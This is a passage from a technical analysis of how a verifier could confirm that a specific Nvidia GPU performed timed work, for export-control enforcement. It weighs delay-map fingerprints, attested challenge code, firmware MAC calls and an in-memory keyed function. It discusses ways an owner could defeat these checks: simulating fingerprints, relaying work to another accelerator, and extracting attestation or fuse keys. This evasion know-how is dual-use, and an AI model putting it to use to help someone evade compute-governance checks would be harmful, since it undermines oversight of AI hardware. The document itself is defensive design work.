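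**Simulation.** An owner can run either test on the chip as often as they like and use the results to model it. The delay map seems especially vulnerable to this. Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula reproduces 98% of the variation in their L40 map. For 142 cores and 256 memory probes, the formula needs about 800 numbers, or roughly 3 kilobytes. The order in which cores reach a shared counter probably depends partly on the same distances, so a good delay map might also help an owner predict Tee and Happel's fingerprints. Nobody appears to have tried this, but Bellemare notes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) that machine learning has defeated similar fingerprints.

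**Ageing.** Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. The typical core's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. That rules out rapid drift, but a chip may be in use for five years, more than 7,000 times as long. Tee and Happel say the effects of temperature, transport and restarts still need testing. If fingerprints drift, the verifier will have to update its records from time to time, which could let an owner gradually replace a real fingerprint with a simulated one.

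Alpay and Alpay argue that the map prevents relaying because a different chip cannot reproduce it. This would hold if the verifier could be sure the measurement was live. In their setting, a tenant who suspects the provider runs the measurement on a rented GPU. Under export controls, the suspect is the chip's owner, who runs the measuring program and can make it return any numbers. Tee and Happel's fingerprint works here only if the owner cannot produce the right numbers without the chip.

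An attested program could take the measurement and sign it, but the test would then depend on the ordinary identity key again. The fingerprint would still be a useful second check, since an owner who had copied the key would also have to imitate the chip. The fingerprint can't easily replace the key calls in a loop, because one measurement takes 2.9 seconds and its noisy output would make an honest chip's later steps unpredictable.

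### Three ways to build the test

A designer has roughly three options. The table and the details of each option are inferences from the documented hardware, and Nvidia has not announced any of the options as a product.

| Route | What has to change | Who has to act | Owner it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested challenge code | Test software and the approved virtual machine | Verifier, with owners enabling confidential mode | One who controls only software |
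| Firmware for fast key calls | GPU firmware and a new command for programs | Nvidia, with owners installing the update | One who controls software or has broken the host's enclave |
| Keyed function in the memory path | The chip itself | Nvidia and its manufacturer | The same owners, and most of those using a helper in the next rack |

**Attested challenge code** could already run on Hopper and Blackwell chips. The verifier would approve a virtual machine containing the test, and the host processor would sign a statement that this virtual machine was running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote party checking this statement together with the GPU's report. The virtual machine would then send the work to the GPU over their encrypted connection.

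If the owner can't read the session keys, each encrypted exchange can serve as a key call. The virtual machine sends a fresh value, the GPU uses it in the next piece of work, and a copy engine encrypts the result. The owner can delay or forward these messages but can't give the work to a different GPU, because that GPU would lack the keys. The approved program should also number its steps, because the IBM and Ohio State researchers found that some information about driver commands travels unencrypted, which might allow a host to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

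Attestation should add little work. *EnclaveX* reports that attesting the application as well as the virtual machine and GPU added about 1% to attestation time, although the researchers had to skip some checks because their hardware was pre-production. Intel offers a service that checks its processor's statement, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and returns a combined result. A government using it would depend on both companies' services. Intel also warns that the verifier's nonce can expire before Nvidia replies, so the timed test should not wait for that reply.

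Owners would have to interrupt their work to turn on confidential mode, because the change takes effect only after the GPU restarts. They would also need a compatible Intel or AMD processor. Nvidia's release notes (2025) list single-GPU support for Hopper and two Blackwell products, and a mode for groups of eight Hopper GPUs. The group mode doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs, so it offers weaker evidence of which GPU did the work.

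The main weakness of this route is the host processor. An owner who extracts the processor's attestation key by tapping its memory connection could sign for a fake virtual machine and read the session keys inside it. The owner could then move the work to another accelerator and use the original GPU only for its report, which would make the test no stronger than a plain signature.

New firmware could let the compute engine and a security processor exchange data without the host. A program on the compute engine would write a hash of its result to a reserved place in protected memory. The security processor would read the hash, add the challenge and step number, calculate a MAC with a temporary key that stays inside the processor until the test is over, and write the MAC back.

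SEC2 may already have most of the functions the scheme needs. It checks MACs on commands from the driver, and checking a MAC normally requires calculating it. The copy engines are another option if firmware can give them a key without exposing it to the driver. They would then compute a tag over a step's whole result at high speed. However, their encrypted output normally goes to unprotected memory, which the compute engine can't read in confidential mode, so the firmware would also need a way to return the tag to the compute engine.

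Only Nvidia can make this change, because the chip runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that firmware or driver updates may be enough for some verification mechanisms. For this scheme, Nvidia would first have to measure how quickly its security processors can return a MAC. At Caliptra's 5 microseconds per MAC, the compute engine would hardly have to wait, but a delay of several milliseconds would leave it idle most of the time. An attestation report would show whether the owner had installed the right firmware version.

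The update would work even if the owner had broken the host processor's enclave. It would not stop a faster accelerator in the next rack from doing the work, because the messages between the key and the compute engine would still be small. It would also let ordinary programs send requests to a processor that protects the identity key, so Nvidia would have to keep the new command very simple.

Putting a keyed function in the memory path would make a nearby helper machine much less useful. During the test, a circuit between the memory and the compute engine would transform every block of data with a temporary key. The compute engine would calculate with the transformed data, and the results would determine which blocks it read next. The engine would not have to wait for a separate key call.

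A helper without the key would need all the transformed data, not just a short message at each step. Alpay and Alpay measured a peak memory bandwidth of 6,986 gigabytes per second on a B200. Sending data that fast would take 140 network lines of 400 Gbit/s each. The owner might need fewer lines if the calculation used only a small part of each block, so the challenge would have to depend on all the data it read.

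This route requires a new chip, so it can't help with accelerators already sold. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such changes have long lead times. The circuit would also use chip area and could slow down memory, although Nvidia could switch the circuit off outside tests. The copy engines already have encryption, which suggests that the circuit is feasible, but they handle transfers in and out of the GPU, not every read by the compute engine.

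A new chip could also store its identity key differently. Bellemare warns that someone with the right equipment can read fuses by imaging them, and prefers a PUF that recreates one fixed key each time the chip starts. Such a PUF gives an attacker very few responses to train a machine-learning model on, and is already common in commercial devices. It would protect the key while the chip is off, but the circuits still have to handle the key when the chip is on. Nvidia's current protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, and Tee and Happel suggest that ion beams or laser microscopes could extract its keys. An owner who extracted the key could defeat all three routes.
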